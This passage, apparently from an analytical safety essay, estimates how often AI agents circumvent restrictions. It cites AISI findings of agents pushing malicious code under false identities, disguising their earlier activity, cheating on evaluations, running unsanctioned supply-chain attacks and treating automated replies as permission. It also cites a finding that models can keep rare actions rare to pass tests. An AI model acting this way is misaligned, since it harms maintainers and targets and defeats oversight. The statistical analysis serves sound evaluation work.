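| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All, at one common rate | 122 | 19 | 10 | 18 |

Most of the clustering remains when only Mythos 5's runs are counted. Seventeen independent actions would fall in nine or fewer of its 43 runs only about once in 3,000 times. The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends on how AISI divided a continuous stream of activity into actions. AISI likewise reports that the cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and arose mainly from one agent's sustained activity.

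That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the episode from AISI's technical report. If the agent had sampled each action independently from a policy that rarely does such things, it would have been very unlikely to pursue the same goal for a day and a half. A plan chosen early and followed, with new tactics after each setback, would explain this behavior much better.

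Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but this isn't a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do the same in a fresh, isolated run. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with others working on the challenge and gave instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so some of the ten runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. In other runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The repair agent is in the same situation when it runs out of ideas, and its rate of circumvention jumps. AISI notes that the prompt mistake can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

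It is also debatable which restriction the agents circumvented. The prompt named the networks that were in scope, but OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI had considered such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, and AISI can't say how far the agents understood that the people they contacted were real. The runs are therefore stronger evidence about how agents pursue a goal over many hours than about how often they defy a clear order.

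### Cheating in routine tests

A larger sample supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking tests whose rules limit how the model may find a hidden string of characters. AISI counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. A language model monitor read each trajectory and labelled attempts to cheat.

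Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder, a news site, lists the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 rate has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, even if the runs were independent, so the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

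Models often tried several methods during the evaluation, sometimes more than one in a single run. In a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, one model kept going until it was trying to reach AISI's evaluation systems from a service elsewhere on the internet. Some models also wrote in their reasoning about whether a step would be cheating and then took it. These cases look like search, but in many others the model wrote nothing about the forbidden step before taking it, which would fit a slip, a habit or a decision that the written reasoning left out.

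AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and suggests that training methods, including alignment training, matter more. But even if more capable models try to cheat no more often, they can succeed more often. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Breaking in was the assigned task, so the runs measured skill rather than obedience, but they show that the stronger models could use routes that the weaker one could not.

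Studies of ordinary errors over long runs, such as those by Sinha and colleagues and by Ord, are only indirect evidence about circumvention because they measured failures at permitted tasks. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into a part that stays the same when a model repeats a task and a part that varies between attempts. The varying part made up a larger share of the error when models spent longer reasoning and acting.

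That result concerns variation between runs, so it doesn't favour independent slips over search. An agent that picked a different bad plan each time and then pursued it single-mindedly for hours would also have highly variable errors. Distinguishing slips from search requires looking at how the attempts are arranged within each run, as one can do for AISI's 122.

### From a share of runs to a rate per step

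In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). These attacks plant malicious code in software that the real target relies on. Two earlier OpenAI models had lower rates, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 6.3% and GPT-5.5 at zero. AISI had again switched off the filters that block hacking, and the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

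The percentage of runs, 29.2%, isn't enough to calculate a rate per step that could be applied to jobs of other lengths. That calculation also requires the number of steps per run and the assumption that the rate stays the same from step to step. With a constant rate h over n steps, 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.292, so h is 0.34% if a run has 100 steps, 0.035% if it has 1,000 and 0.0035% if it has 10,000.

That assumption can't be quite right here, because an attack takes a series of actions and no agent can complete one at its first step. To show how much this matters, the table gives several predictions for runs ten times as long, all consistent with the same test results.

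| How the chance of an attack arises | GPT-6 Astra, runs ten times as long | GPT-5.6 Sol, runs ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses a plan once, at the start | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| The rate falls during a run | 75% | 23% |
| The rate is constant | 97% | 48% |
| The rate rises during a run | over 99.9% | 87% |

For the falling rate, the accumulated risk grows as the length to the power 0.6, about the value Hamilton's curves gave for failures at ordinary tasks. The rising rate uses a power of 1.5, chosen only for illustration. The evidence for sustained activity makes the first row more plausible, but an agent that reconsiders its plan whenever it gets stuck would fall somewhere below that row.

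If each run is a single softmax choice between attacking and staying in scope, we can compare models without knowing the number of steps. GPT-6 Astra's odds of attacking were about six times GPT-5.6 Sol's. If both models had the same base odds, Astra's gain from attacking was higher by 1.8 times the temperature. Part of that difference could be skill, since a more skilled agent values an attack more highly if it expects to succeed, and is more likely to finish an attack it starts.

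GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to a list of local systems, the model still sometimes completed attacks on targets on the simulated internet. So a clear instruction didn't remove all the risk, and the missing instruction in July can't explain everything agents do out of scope.

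OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to circumvent controls or take destructive actions in browsing and office settings. Both results can be right because the tests covered different situations. Most coding tasks can be finished without leaving the permitted scope, whereas AISI built its simulation around situations in which earlier agents had gone wrong. A newer model can misbehave less often than its predecessor in ordinary work but more often in the most tempting situations, and a company that gives the agent long, difficult jobs will encounter more of those situations.

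### What a clean record leaves open

GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in AISI's simulation, but its true rate need not be zero. If an agent circumvents its restrictions in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no circumvention in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, any rate up to about 1% is still open at 95% confidence, and after 3,000 runs any rate up to about 0.1%. The confidence level means that a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. If AISI had run GPT-5.5 fifty times, for instance, the absence of attacks would leave open any rate up to about 6%, close to what it measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

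If the true rate is the highest that n clean tests can't rule out at 95% confidence, the next n runs have a 95% chance of containing at least one circumvention. So a company that tests its agent on 1,000 jobs and sees no circumvention can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one in the next 1,000. That is the pessimistic end of the range. Someone who considered every rate equally likely before the tests would put the chance at about one half, and someone with good reason to expect a low rate would put it lower. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any circumvention in 1,000 jobs is below 1%, the company would need to show that the rate is below one in 100,000 per job, which takes about 300,000 clean test jobs.

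Runs of this kind are expensive. Help Net Security reports that on AISI's hardened network, a median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success. Three thousand runs, enough to get the limit down to 0.1%, would cost about $500,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.3 million with GPT-6 Astra. A large developer could afford that for one kind of task, but getting the limit down to 0.001% would cost a hundred times as much.

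The rule also requires independent runs. Suppose a company runs each of 30 tasks ten times, for 300 test runs, and whether the agent circumvents the filter depends entirely on the task. Repeating a task then adds no information, so 300 runs without circumvention are consistent with a rate of up to about 10% among new tasks, instead of 1%. Runs are also not independent when the inclination to circumvent arises by chance in training and all copies of the agent share it, since every run tests the same trained agent.

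A huge number of records can also be less informative than it looks because few of them may have offered an opportunity for the behaviour being counted. After several of its models had broken into real organisations during tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity, a rate of less than one in two million transcripts. But all four came from tests by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and a configuration error had then connected them to the internet. The rate for an agent in that position is four divided by the number of runs with the error, which must be far smaller than 9.2 million.

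OpenAI likewise wrote in July that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access to its long-running model. If users had started 1,000 independent long sessions in that time, and the monitor and staff had missed nothing, a rate of up to 0.3% per session would still be plausible. That rate would be for the agent with its new monitor, which can pause a session before an attempt succeeds, so it wouldn't measure how often the agent would circumvent a restriction if the monitor failed.

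### Short tests and long jobs

A company with a fixed testing budget must choose between many short runs and a few long ones. Suppose it can test 30,000 steps and wants to know the risk in jobs of 10,000 steps. The table shows the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of at least one circumvention in such a job, if none occurs in testing.

| Test plan | Constant rate per step | Plan chosen at the start and acted on early | Rate that rises only after step 1,000 |
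|---|---|---|---|
| 300 runs of 100 steps | 63% | 1% | 100% |
| 30 runs of 1,000 steps | 63% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 3 runs of 10,000 steps | 63% | 63% | 63% |

If the chance of circumvention is the same at every step, only the total number of steps matters, and 30,000 steps without a circumvention don't rule out a rate of one in 10,000. Many short runs are much better than a few long ones at finding agents that sometimes start with a bad plan, because each run is another chance to see such a plan. But no number of short runs provides evidence about what happens late in a job, including effects that need time to develop, such as a forgotten instruction, a long series of failures, or a connection that is only worth opening when a thousand steps remain.

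The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before allowing broader internal use of its models as agents. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use, and that long runs with network access were hard to test in a short period. A median-length run by GPT-6 Astra on AISI's network would have taken more than 24 hours.

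Testers can save effort by starting tests in the middle of a job. Suppose that the repair agent gets badly stuck in 1% of jobs, and the company saves the state of 150 independent jobs at that point and lets the agent continue from each. If the agent doesn't circumvent the filter in any of these runs, the rule of three limits its circumvention rate in stuck jobs to about 2%. Since only 1% of jobs get stuck, circumvention in stuck jobs adds at most about 0.02% to the overall rate. Getting a limit that low by running whole jobs from the beginning would take 15,000 clean runs.

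This approach reduces the number of tests needed only if testers know which situations are dangerous. In the example, the 150 tests put no upper bound on the risk in the 99% of jobs that never get stuck. OpenAI's replays have the same limitation because they began from failures that had already occurred. OpenAI also says that a replay won't always lead the model to repeat the same bad action. AISI, as quoted by Help Net Security, says that information from past incidents is valuable for assessing a model, but that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown. It calls this an open technical question.

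All these calculations assume that an agent doesn't adjust its rate to pass tests. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*, an ICML 2026 paper, found that current models can keep an action's frequency very low when asked to, so a test sample with no circumventions is weaker evidence if the model might be trying to pass.

### Estimating a rate without seeing an event

When an event is too rare to appear in tests, one can try to extrapolate from cases that come close. Jones and colleagues do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating how likely each of many queries is to trigger a behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and they extend that trend to the scale of a deployment.

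Suppose the riskiest of the repair agent's 1,000 test jobs has a 0.1% chance of ending in circumvention, and the test results suggest that this highest chance triples with each tenfold increase in the number of jobs. Going from 1,000 jobs to a million takes three tenfold increases, so the riskiest of a million jobs would have about a 2.7% chance. The developer can do this calculation even if no test run ended in circumvention, as long as it can estimate the small probabilities another way, for example from the probabilities the model gives to particular outputs.

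The forecast assumes that the deployed agent will meet the same mix of jobs as in the tests, and that the pattern among the riskiest test jobs continues beyond them. Either assumption fails if the danger comes from something absent from the test jobs. A leftover note from an earlier agent, like the messages in AISI's incident, could raise the chance of circumvention in one job from almost nothing to near certainty, even if no test job showed an intermediate risk. Long runs are also hard to forecast because the probability of a whole attack depends on thousands of outputs and on how other systems respond, so the developer can't calculate it directly from the model.

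Another approach would estimate the rate from the network's internal values. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an engineering assistant that takes a project description and suggests an action. A second network, the catastrophe detector, decides whether the action would cause large-scale harm. The paper proposes treating the two as a single network, starting with a distribution over project descriptions, and calculating an approximate distribution of the internal values layer by layer. The final layer gives an estimate of the probability that the detector answers yes, without anyone having to find a description that leads to that answer.

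The simplest version approximates the values at each layer by a normal distribution with the right averages and correlations. Another treats them as sums of features that vary independently. The Center gives the example of a detector that responds only if an action is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a different feature produces each extreme value, and each feature is independently active one time in a hundred, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

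The assumption of independence matters as much here as it does when multiplying per-step rates. If one deliberate plan activates all 20 features together, the probability could be as high as one in a hundred. Deliberate behaviour is also part of why the Center finds the approach promising. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by accident, so a system that sometimes chooses them will take them much more often than a harmless one. A rough estimate might then be enough to tell the two apart, provided the method picks up the features that vary together.

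In the Center's experiments, the approach had not yet outperformed methods based on importance sampling, which try suspicious inputs more often than they would normally occur and then correct the average for the oversampling. The Center also says it doesn't yet know how to build a detector with the properties it assumes. The starting distribution is another problem for a long-running agent, because the agent's inputs at step 5,000 depend on everything it did in the first 4,999. Anyone applying the method would have to estimate how often the agent gets itself into dangerous situations before estimating what it does there.
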